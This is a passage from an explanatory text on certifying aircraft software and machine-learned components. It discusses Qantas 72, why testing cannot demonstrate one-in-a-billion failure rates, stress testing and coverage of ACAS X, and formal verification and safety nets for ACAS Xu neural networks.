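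The ATSB found that Airbus had used peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations when it developed the system in 1991 and 1992. None of these revealed the flaw, because the process had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. More testing against the same requirements would probably not have helped, and neither would a dissimilar computer whose programmers had worked from the same description of the filter. Somebody would have had to think of one more abnormal case, in which a second spike follows the first after 1.2 seconds.

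The faulty unit probably labelled the value of another parameter as an angle of attack. It marked these false angles as valid, so they resemble the inliers in Kaakai and colleagues' scheme. The unit's built-in checks covered almost every potential problem, but not this one. The same unit had produced spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006 without causing an upset, much as the earlier ATR incidents had ended without a crash.

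Investigators never established what triggered the fault. They judged a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and radio interference each unlikely, and could not tell whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. Airbus could fix the aircraft anyway. It issued a bulletin to operators eight days after the accident and, according to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, redesigned the filter so that false data from any one unit would not affect it. The redesign is a good example of the fail-safe principle because the new filter doesn't depend on knowing why a unit sends bad data.

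The redesign does not cover false data from several units at once. Less than two months after the Qantas accident, an Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. Water had frozen inside two of its three angle-of-attack sensors and held them at similar values. A filter that follows the majority would have accepted the readings from the two frozen sensors.

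Qantas 72 is also evidence that the certification method works fairly well. The ATSB knew of no other case in which this flaw had affected an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The investigators judged that the flaw was very unlikely to cause anything worse, so they classed its effect as hazardous, which has a permitted rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The system had therefore met its safety target, even though it injured 119 people. But a rate based on one event is very uncertain, and nobody could have calculated it in 1992 because nobody knew the flaw existed.

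In both the icing case and Qantas 72, the manufacturer fixed its own aircraft once it understood the problem, but the general lesson was harder to apply. Regulators took 20 years to add the icing condition to the rules, even though it was a physical condition they could measure. Qantas 72 showed that reviewers can miss an abnormal case, and no rule can list the cases they will miss. The ATSB called for research into how engineers evaluate designs, and for better tools and training for them. On the 737 MAX ten years later, the false angle of attack again came from one sensor, and a different manufacturer had misjudged what would follow.

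Engineers would probably learn less from accidents involving a machine-learning system. The ATSB could describe the A330's flaw in a sentence, and Airbus could remove it by rewriting a known part of the program. If a neural network had filtered the readings, engineers could have added examples of repeated spikes to its training data and retrained it. But retraining can change any of the parameters, including those behind responses that were already correct, so the engineers would have to repeat the earlier tests. They would also have no written rule for checking whether the new network could handle spikes 1.1 or 1.3 seconds apart.

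## Why testing cannot establish safety in rare cases

Engineers who have no written rule to check can still test a retrained network on spikes 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 seconds apart. If enough tests could show that a learned system was safe, the missing rule would matter much less. For the most critical functions nobody can realistically run enough of them, and this is the main step in an argument against approving learned systems for such functions:

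1. A function whose failure would be catastrophic must fail in that way less than about once in 10⁹ flight hours.
2. The applicant has to show this by testing or by an argument from the design.
3. Testing cannot show it.
4. The usual argument from design needs requirements that engineers can trace to code, and nobody can trace a trained model's parameters to requirements.

Therefore, an authority cannot approve a trained model for such a function.

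The conclusion is slightly stronger than the premises support. They rule out only the usual argument from design, so another kind of argument, such as a mathematical proof about the network, might still succeed. The first three premises also apply to programmed software, so only the fourth is specific to learned systems.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot demonstrate such low failure rates. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

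The core of it is a short calculation. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is given by:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

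To bring this upper bound down to 10⁻⁹, testers need 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years. All the world's jet airliners together fly about 75 million hours a year, according to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, so even they would need 40 years, with the same system on every aircraft. The less severe failure conditions are much easier to test for:

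| Failure condition | Target rate per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the fleet of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | About 5 weeks |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Less than a day |

These results assume that the system never fails during the test. If it fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers need 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then correct the fault, they have a different system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the correction could introduce a worse fault, and that only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't.

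Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure of a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is about 114,000 years with ten copies running at once and 114 years with 10,000.

Finding and removing bugs brings quickly diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. This limits how much earlier engineers can stop testing by extrapolating from the rate at which they find and remove bugs. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

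A tester who already has good reason to trust the system can accept a shorter test, but most of the confidence comes from that earlier belief. Littlewood and Strigini describe someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only 1,000. That person must more or less believe in those odds before the test begins.

The bound also holds only if future conditions match those of the test. Suppose a system fails once in every million hours of freezing drizzle and never in other weather. For an airline that spends one flight hour in 10,000 in freezing drizzle, the overall rate is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰, well within the target. If the airline opens routes that spend one hour in 100 in freezing drizzle, the rate on those routes is 10⁻⁸, ten times the target, with the same software. Three billion hours of testing on the old routes would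 not have revealed the higher rate.

### The number of combinations

Accumulating flight hours is an inefficient way to test rare cases, because most hours are uneventful. Testers could instead test difficult conditions directly by trying every combination of input limits, but the number of combinations doubles with each added input. The helicopter weight estimator's 14 inputs have only 28 limits, two for each input, but these form 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations in which every input is at one of its limits. With 20 inputs, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

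Each additional parameter doubles the number of corners. A computer running one simulation per second could test a million corners in 12 days, and fewer would need testing because many are infeasible, such as a standing start at 15,000 feet. Forty parameters have about 1.1 trillion corners, which would take the same computer 35,000 years.

Testing combinations of extreme values is also not enough. An engineer who loads a bridge to its limit can infer that it will carry lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can't make this inference about software, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. A neural network can likewise be right at both ends of a range and wrong in the middle. Testing every combination of ten values for each of 20 parameters would require 10²⁰ simulations, which would take about 3 million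 years at a million per second. The order and timing of inputs multiply the number again. On Qantas 72, for example, the dangerous input was a pair of spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

### Is one failure in a billion hours too strict?

Regulators arrived at 10⁻⁹ partly by an arbitrary assumption, but relaxing it to 10⁻⁷ would not make testing practical. Testers would still need ten years of flying by a fleet of 1,000 aircraft to demonstrate that rate. The 10⁻⁹ target is also less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of that size has about a one-in-ten chance over 30 years of at least one catastrophic failure from a single function, and each aircraft has many critical systems. At 10⁻⁷, the same fleet could expect about nine such failures.

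A better objection is that the safety target applies to the whole function, of which the model is only one part. Suppose a learned landing aid gives a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours, and an independent check misses one in 100,000 of these. Together they let through one dangerous output in a billion hours. Showing that the model meets its own rate of one in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 hours without a failure. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, British nuclear guidelines followed similar reasoning. The guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that needed greater reliability had to have separate safety mechanisms.

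This reply is sound as long as the check is independent, and testing cannot establish that either. Butler and Finelli consider separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the programs fail independently, although joint failures were about a thousand times more frequent than they thought.

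In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Fog, for example, makes it harder for both a camera and a pilot to see. Designers therefore have to use physical differences to argue that failures will be independent, for example by showing that a radio landing aid works as well in fog as in clear air. With a good argument of this kind, a learned system can contribute to a critical function without having to meet the 10⁻⁹ target alone.

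### The same problem in programmed software

Authorities approve conventional flight-control software based on evidence of careful development under DO-178. Nobody has tested such software for 3 billion hours before approving it, so defenders of learned systems can reasonably ask why a model should have to meet that standard.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that certification demanded a very low failure rate and then accepted evidence that could not show it, and that this was a reason to worry about conventional software as well. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they report that some people had since cited their argument to defend the existing practice, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, authorities are right not to ask for it. Other experts rejected failure probabilities for design errors altogether and wanted better development methods. Littlewood and Strigini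 reply that choosing between methods requires estimating how often each one produces a safe system, which is itself a probability.

One difference is the service record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a development method and then sees it succeed n times out of n. The probability that it succeeds the next time is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula estimates the chance that the next project will meet its safety target as about 99% after 100 successes and 50% with no record. It treats all projects as equally similar, which makes the established method look better than it should. A good record also proves little, because a 1% chance of missing the target is large when the target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Even so, programmed avionics has decades of service, while learned systems have almost none in critical functions.

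A system can be unsafe despite a good record and a careful analysis. The flaw behind Qantas 72 went undetected through reviews, tests and millions of flight hours. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses are often wrong when they conclude that accidents are as improbable as regulators require.

The objection is therefore partly right. Authorities already approve software without a demonstrated failure rate of 10⁻⁹, so they can't consistently reject a learned system just because it lacks one. Their reason for rejecting it has to be that, unlike programmed software, it has no service record and no rules that people can read, review and trace to requirements.

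### Faster testing in simulation

Testing is practical for some systems because they receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a day, and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to see a failure at the target rate within about 16 months. For flight controls, which take about ten inputs a second, the same calculation gives 1.14 million years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

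About 340 computers, each running simulations 1,000 times faster than real time, could simulate 3 billion flight hours in a year, so computing power no longer prevents testing from reaching a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in 2011 and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. They added that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulator is right and whether the program that marks each answer as correct or incorrect can be trusted. Simulated hours can bound the failure rate only for the conditions simulated, so a simulator without snow provides no bound on failures in snow.

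Collision avoidance is close to the best case for testing by simulation, because a simulator needs to model only the movements of a few aircraft. Katz and colleagues describe models that researchers built from nine months of American radar recordings, which can generate any number of realistic encounters between two aircraft. The usual measure is the near mid-air collision, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If its probability is 10⁻⁹ per encounter, a reliable estimate still takes billions of simulations. Flight tests can check the simulator against only a small number of encounters. In two major tests of the airliner version of ACAS X, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters.

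Testers can reduce the number of simulations by making dangerous encounters more common than they are in reality and correcting for it afterwards. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in service and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated failure probability after N simulations is:

(1/N) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. Suppose a situation occurs on one flight in a million and testers put it into half of their simulated flights. Each failure they see there counts as 10⁻⁶ / 0.5, or two millionths of a failure. The method is mathematically sound, but it moves the difficulty into p. If the situation is really 100 times more common than the testers assumed, the failures in it are 100 times more common too, and rare situations are the ones whose frequency is least certain.

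*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to a neural network that detects runways. The researchers varied the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. For each pair of values, a simulator drew the runway, and the network either found it or missed it. The researchers then fitted a simpler statistical model to the results to predict where the network would fail. They chose the next tests where the model's predictions were uncertain, along the predicted boundary between success and failure, and at the most likely failures inside that boundary. Finally, they used the statistical model to estimate the failure probability, weighting each position by how often aircraft would be there.

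They report that their method gave more accurate estimates with far fewer simulations than other methods, and in 2023 it was supplementing the FAA certification of learned components for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The estimate covers only what the two parameters describe, so it leaves out failures caused by snow unless the simulator also includes snow.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

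Another approach is to look for failures directly instead of measuring the failure rate. In adaptive stress testing, a program searches for the most likely sequence of events that would make the system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

At each step of a simulated encounter, the search program chose how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. At the end it received a score with three parts:

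- a reward if the encounter ended in a near mid-air collision;
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it did not;
- the sum of the logarithms of the probability of each step, which is lower for stranger flying.

Over thousands of attempts, the program learned which choices led to higher scores. The distance penalty helped it improve even before it had found a failure, and the third part of the score kept it from simply steering one aircraft into the other. The program didn't need access to the inner workings of ACAS X, so the same method can test a neural network.

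The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. Usually several things had to go wrong together. In one case, two aircraft were turning towards each other and crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded to their advisories. The pilot told to climb therefore started from below the other aircraft.

In encounters between three aircraft, the search exposed a weakness in coordination, which the systems handle in pairs. In rare arrangements, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two and all three got the same advisory, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. Every pair had followed the normal procedure. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem and were working on it, which suggests that the search finds faults that matter.

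The 18 in 100 is not a failure rate, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near collision and then used a search designed to cause one. They calculated a probability density for each failure, which can rank failures by plausibility but doesn't show how many flight hours would pass between them. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because a failure may be impossible or the program may have missed it.

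The search also cannot find a failure that the simulator excludes. The simulated sensors had no noise. The simulated pilots always complied fully with an advisory after a fixed delay, so the search could not have produced a crew who kept following a controller's order to descend, as one did at Überlingen.

Adaptive stress testing is more informative when it compares two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS II side by side from 2,700 starting situations and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They found 28 such failures of ACAS X and 39 of TCAS II. ACAS X also did better in large random simulations, including one of 75 million encounters in which near collisions were 17% less likely with ACAS X. An applicant who has retrained a network could use the same method to look for cases that only the old version handles.

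### From a failure rate to a permitted error rate

Only the premise about traceability is specific to learned systems, and two recent lines of work try to provide part of the missing traceability. One gives the model a requirement that engineers can trace to the safety assessment, even though they can't trace the model's parameters.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the example of a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about no-entry signs. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive camera images, and programmed logic confirms the sign if the network found it in at least six. The safety assessment treats a missing warning as a minor failure condition and allows the learned component to miss a sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The component misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images.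 If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of this is:

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. With p = 0.1 the result is about 5 in 100,000, comfortably within the allowance. The limit is reached at about p = 0.124. The network can therefore miss one image in ten and still be good enough. Pai also calculates that 26,393 independent test images are enough to measure its error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger discrepancy. That is a realistic amount of data.

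The formula again assumes that errors are independent, but successive images of the same sign are nearly identical, so glare that hides it in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses all 12 images on one approach in ten and none on the others. Its error rate per image is still 10%, but the component now fails on one approach in ten, 2,000 times as often as the formula predicts.

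Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He uses the formula only to set the requirement and says that engineers must verify the system with realistic sequences of images. They can do this for a minor failure condition, where about 15,000 encounters with signs and no missed warning would be enough, but not for a catastrophic one. The formula is dangerous in the catastrophic case because it implies that a network that misses one image in 50 would make a component that fails less than once in a billion taxi operations. An applicant could present that as a derivation of 10⁻⁹, although it would rest almost entirely on the false assumption that the images are independent.

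### Measuring how much of the domain the tests cover

The other line of work is a search for a replacement for structural coverage, which reveals little about a neural network. In its guidance, EASA asks for test data that cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), but it doesn't specify how to measure that coverage. Stefani and colleagues propose dividing the range of each ODD parameter into intervals and counting how many combinations of intervals contain at least one test.

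For VerticalCAS, the collision avoidance design with five parameters, they used 100 intervals for the altitude difference, 32 for the vertical speed of each aircraft, 60 for the time to closest approach and 9 for the previous advisory. Even this small domain has 55,296,000 combinations. They then reduced it in two steps:

| Step | Combinations left |
| --- | --- |
| All five parameters | 55,296,000 |
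| Ignore the previous advisory and assume that the other aircraft flies level | 192,000 |
| Remove encounters that cannot become a conflict in the time left, or in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically | 76,416 |

Earlier simulations had recorded 1.97 million states, but these covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. Low coverage was expected because the simulations were not meant to cover the domain, but the result shows that the size of a test set is a poor guide to its coverage. The method also lists the missing combinations, which testers can turn into new scenarios.

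Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination. This is plausible for much of the last step, which uses the physics of the encounter, but less convincing for the step before, which removed 99.7% of the combinations. At Überlingen both aircraft were descending, so testers who assumed that the intruder was flying level would have left that encounter out and still reported full coverage.

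Full coverage would also provide only limited evidence of safety. Stefani and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient, because a combination counts as covered after a single test, whether or not the model gave the right answer. Even if the answer was right, the reasoning that gives 3/n shows that one success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 95% in that combination. Showing that the model fails less than once in 1,000 times in each of the 76,416 combinations would take about 3,000 successful tests in each, or 229 million in total. Simulators can run that many tests, but a failure rate of one in 1,000 is still a million times higher than one in a billion.

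## What can be proved about a neural network

Even hundreds of millions of simulated tests leave gaps between the tested points. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that nobody would think to test. Researchers have had the most success with small networks that take a few numbers as input, and their standard example is a neural network version of ACAS Xu.

### Replacing a table with 45 networks

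ACAS Xu, the member of the ACAS X family designed for drones, advises turns rather than climbs or descents. Its five possible advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3° per second. Like the other ACAS X systems, it looks up the action with the best score in a precomputed table. The table is more than 2 GB, which is too large for typical avionics hardware.

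Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe, they used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks need less than 3 MB. Each has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder);
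- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's heading;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's;
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the drone and the intruder.

The inputs pass through six layers of 50 units, and the network produces a score for each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, far fewer than a network that processes images.

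*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reported that the networks did as well in simulation as the lookup table they compressed. But a network also gives answers for situations that fall between the table's finite entries, and nobody has compared those answers with anything. Katz and colleagues argued that even the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier testing could not rule out a wrong answer in those situations.

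### One property and how to prove it

One of their safety properties is that if an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not advise clear of conflict. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, this becomes:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

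The property rules out a glaring error but not much else. Proving it doesn't show that the drone turns early enough, because at these speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second. A network that always turned the drone the wrong way would satisfy the property too.

To prove the property, a program called a verifier uses the simple structure of the units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes each unit as active or inactive, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a standard algorithm, the simplex method, can determine whether any input in the region breaks the property.

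Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose outputs it adds together. The verifier has to show that the result never exceeds 1:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs that allow this | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| Active | Active | Only 0 | 0 |
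| Inactive | Inactive | Only 0 | 0 |

These four cases cover infinitely many inputs. The trouble is that each extra unit doubles the number of cases, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most of them:

1. It writes the network as a set of equations, then adds the limits of the region and the assumption that the property is false.
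2. It looks for values that satisfy all of these, at first allowing a unit's output to disagree with its input.
3. It repairs the disagreements one at a time.
4. It calculates the range of each unit's sum. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit has only one possible state.
5. If it has had to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem in two, with the unit active in one half and inactive in the other.

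The property is proved if every branch ends in a contradiction, because then no input can break it. If the search finds an input that does break it, engineers can run that counterexample through the network.

Splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled the rest. But splitting on 30 units can still produce a billion branches, and a larger region leaves more units undecided. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same within a small neighbourhood, and about four hours for a neighbourhood ten times as wide. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method always solves it quickly.

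(Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the errors small. Strictly speaking, this leaves a small chance that a "proved" property is false.)

### What the proofs established

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on dozens, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5.

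| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed limit | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Clear of conflict is never the worst option | 1 proved, 35 false |
| Intruder close and straight ahead (two properties) | Never clear of conflict | 84 proved |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 timed out |
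| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 false |
| Four other situations | One specified advisory | 4 proved |

The head-on property took about 11 minutes per network. A property that covered a much larger region took 50 hours for one network.

The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the researchers decided that the 35 counterexamples to the second property showed acceptable behaviour and that the property was wrong. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement with the table, and they planned to retrain the network.

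Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. In recent editions of VNN-COMP, an annual competition, the leading tools settled nearly all the ACAS Xu checks within about two minutes each. Some can verify image networks with millions of parameters, but only for small changes to a given image.

Proving ten properties falls far short of proving that the advice is right. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the table's advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where the table required a turn.

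Some of the mismatches may be harmless, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one, which would help explain the good results in simulation. The researchers may also have used a different version of the table from the one used to train the networks, since theirs has ten values for the time to loss of vertical separation rather than nine. Even so, a network could satisfy most of the ten properties and still disagree with the table in many of the states that matter most.

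Boniol and colleagues also checked the properties on the tables themselves and found that four failed for at least one previous advisory. They conclude that several properties proved for the networks are false for the system the networks imitate. This conclusion seems overstated. Katz and colleagues required two of the four properties only when the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and the tables satisfy both in that case. The other two concern scores, which Boniol and colleagues' method does not store.

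Binary decision diagrams may remove the need for a neural network altogether. A binary decision diagram is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input, in which branches that lead to the same answers are merged. Converting the tables to diagrams reduced each one from 944 MB to less than 3 MB, or about 12 MB for all five. Each diagram gives exactly the same advice as its table in every listed state. Because it stores only the best advisory and not the scores, it cannot yet weigh several intruders at once.

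### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single moment. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that nobody had proved the 45 networks would prevent a collision from every starting position. Such a proof has to cover a repeating loop in which the network gives advice, the drone turns, the geometry changes and the network gives new advice.

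Reachability analysis checks sets of aircraft positions for possible collisions. Starting from one set, the verifier calculates a simple shape that is certain to include every position the aircraft could reach a second later, then repeats the calculation from that shape. If no shape ever includes a collision, the encounter is safe. If one does, the danger may be real, or the shape may include positions that the aircraft cannot reach. Starting from smaller sets reduces the number of unreachable positions included but requires more calculations.

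*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have proved some properties of this kind for HCAS and VCAS, which are simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. VCAS is the VerticalCAS design used in the coverage study. The paper also cites a 2023 comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance between aircraft, which found no tool that could both settle every question and handle large problems.

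Like the stress tests of ACAS X, a proof about the whole encounter also depends on assumptions about how aircraft respond to the advice.

### Safety nets

Christensen and colleagues take a different approach, in which the network is allowed to be wrong as long as engineers know where. They build what they call a safety net:

1. They run the trained network at every grid point in the original table.
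2. Wherever its advice is wrong, they store the correct advice in a smaller table of exceptions.
3. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point.
4. If that point is among the exceptions, the system uses the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network's.

The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point. They built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS on one workstation:

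| | HCAS | VCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network alone is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

(A MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.)

Both systems respond in well under a millisecond on that workstation, and ACAS X needs one response per second. The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB needed for a table-based ACAS X, a much fuller system. Simply listing the best advisory at each grid point, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter storage would shrink the VCAS version to about 20 MiB. A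 full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, and nobody has shown how large its exceptions table would be.

The guarantee also provides little assurance about the quality of the advice between grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, so rounding could misplace an intruder 56,000 feet away by about 4,400 feet. The original tables avoid this rounding by interpolating between neighbouring entries. For a 2021 ACAS Xu safety net, the network was verified over whole boxes between grid points. This guarantee is stronger, but it covers only fixed speeds and aircraft with no vertical separation left.

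Christensen and colleagues note that even their worst network would be acceptable, because a larger exceptions table would correct its errors. The assurance therefore comes from the original table. If that table gives bad advice in some encounter, the safety net reproduces it. Engineers also can't build a safety net without a complete table of correct answers.

### Robustness, generalisation and distribution shift

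Without such a table, engineers can try to prove that small disturbances won't change the network's answer, or that its average error on new inputs will be low. Neither guarantee covers distribution shift, where the inputs in service differ systematically from the training data.

A robustness proof usually concerns the neighbourhood of one input x. For a chosen distance δ, it shows that:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every input i, then answer(x′) = answer(x)

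Katz and colleagues tested this at five points on one ACAS Xu network. At three of them, the advice stayed the same for every δ up to 0.1. At the other two, a disturbance of no more than 0.05 could change it. The proof shows only that the advice stays the same near x, so a network can be robust at x and still give the wrong advice there.

A generalisation bound is a limit on the average error for new inputs. The simplest kind uses n held-back examples. If the network's error rate on them is e, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most:

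e + √(ln(20) / 2n)

With 10,000 test examples and a measured error rate of 1%, the upper bound on the true error rate is about 2.2%. Other bounds use the training data and add an allowance for the network's complexity. For a large network, this allowance can be so big that the bound doesn't rule out the network being wrong every time.

All these bounds assume that the examples are independent and come from the same conditions as the inputs in service. A bound that is correct for the test conditions can therefore be too low at an airport with more fog. In the earlier example, the software's failure rate rose for the same reason when the airline opened routes with more freezing drizzle. If the examples include no snow, the bound sets no limit on the error in snow.

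Robustness to small changes in an image doesn't fill this gap, because snow changes most of the pixels in a picture of a runway by large amounts. A proof that covered changes that large would also have to cover pictures with no visible runway, for which the correct answer is different.

MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a 2022–2024 project, tested both kinds of guarantee on aviation systems. EASA managed the project with funding from the European Union's research programme, and Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* found that generalisation bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. It also found that most robustness properties could be verified only locally, around particular inputs, and that most available tools were still academic.

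The project also produced an example of distribution shift. According to slides from an EASA conference (2024), an Airbus speech recognition model performed very well on the company's own air traffic control recordings from a few French airports, but poorly on recordings from elsewhere. The slides give the narrow source of the data and differences in audio quality as possible causes. A generalisation bound calculated from the French recordings could have been valid and still not have predicted the poor performance elsewhere.

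### Images of a runway

Camera networks are the hardest to verify, partly because of their size. An image with a million pixels has a million inputs instead of five, and the networks that process images are much larger. Newer verifiers help with this. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, presents a framework based on Reluplex for convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images.

MLEAP's results show that such proofs can become much harder to obtain when the allowed change in the input grows slightly. The researchers tried to prove that a network that recognises craters in space images would give the same answer if every pixel changed slightly. With changes of up to 1 step on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, their better method succeeded for 1,212 of 1,312 images, or 92%. With changes of up to 2 steps, it succeeded for 157, or 12%. The method uses approximations, so a failed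 proof does not mean that the network would give a different answer. EASA's slides leave open whether the cause was the method or a real weakness in the network.

Faster computers and better verifiers could reduce this problem, but engineers would still have to specify which images to check. The head-on property for ACAS Xu begins with five limits that fit on one line. A property for a landing aid would have to cover every image of a runway, and engineers train a network for this task because nobody can write down which pixels make up a runway.

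Engineers can still prove narrower statements about a network. The formula for the loss of contrast in fog has a single density parameter, β. If engineers know the distance to each part of a scene, they can apply the formula to a clear image and use a verifier to check the network at every density in a range, rather than at ten test levels. The result would be useful, but it would cover only one scene in one kind of fog. Snow has no comparable formula, because it can lie in endless patterns.

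Engineers could also connect the network to a program that draws the runway as seen from any position. The verifier could then work with a few numbers again, such as distance, height and angle, and try to prove that the position error stays within limits for a range of approaches. But the proof would apply only to pictures that the program can draw. A dirty lens or an unfamiliar repair to the runway could produce a picture outside that set.

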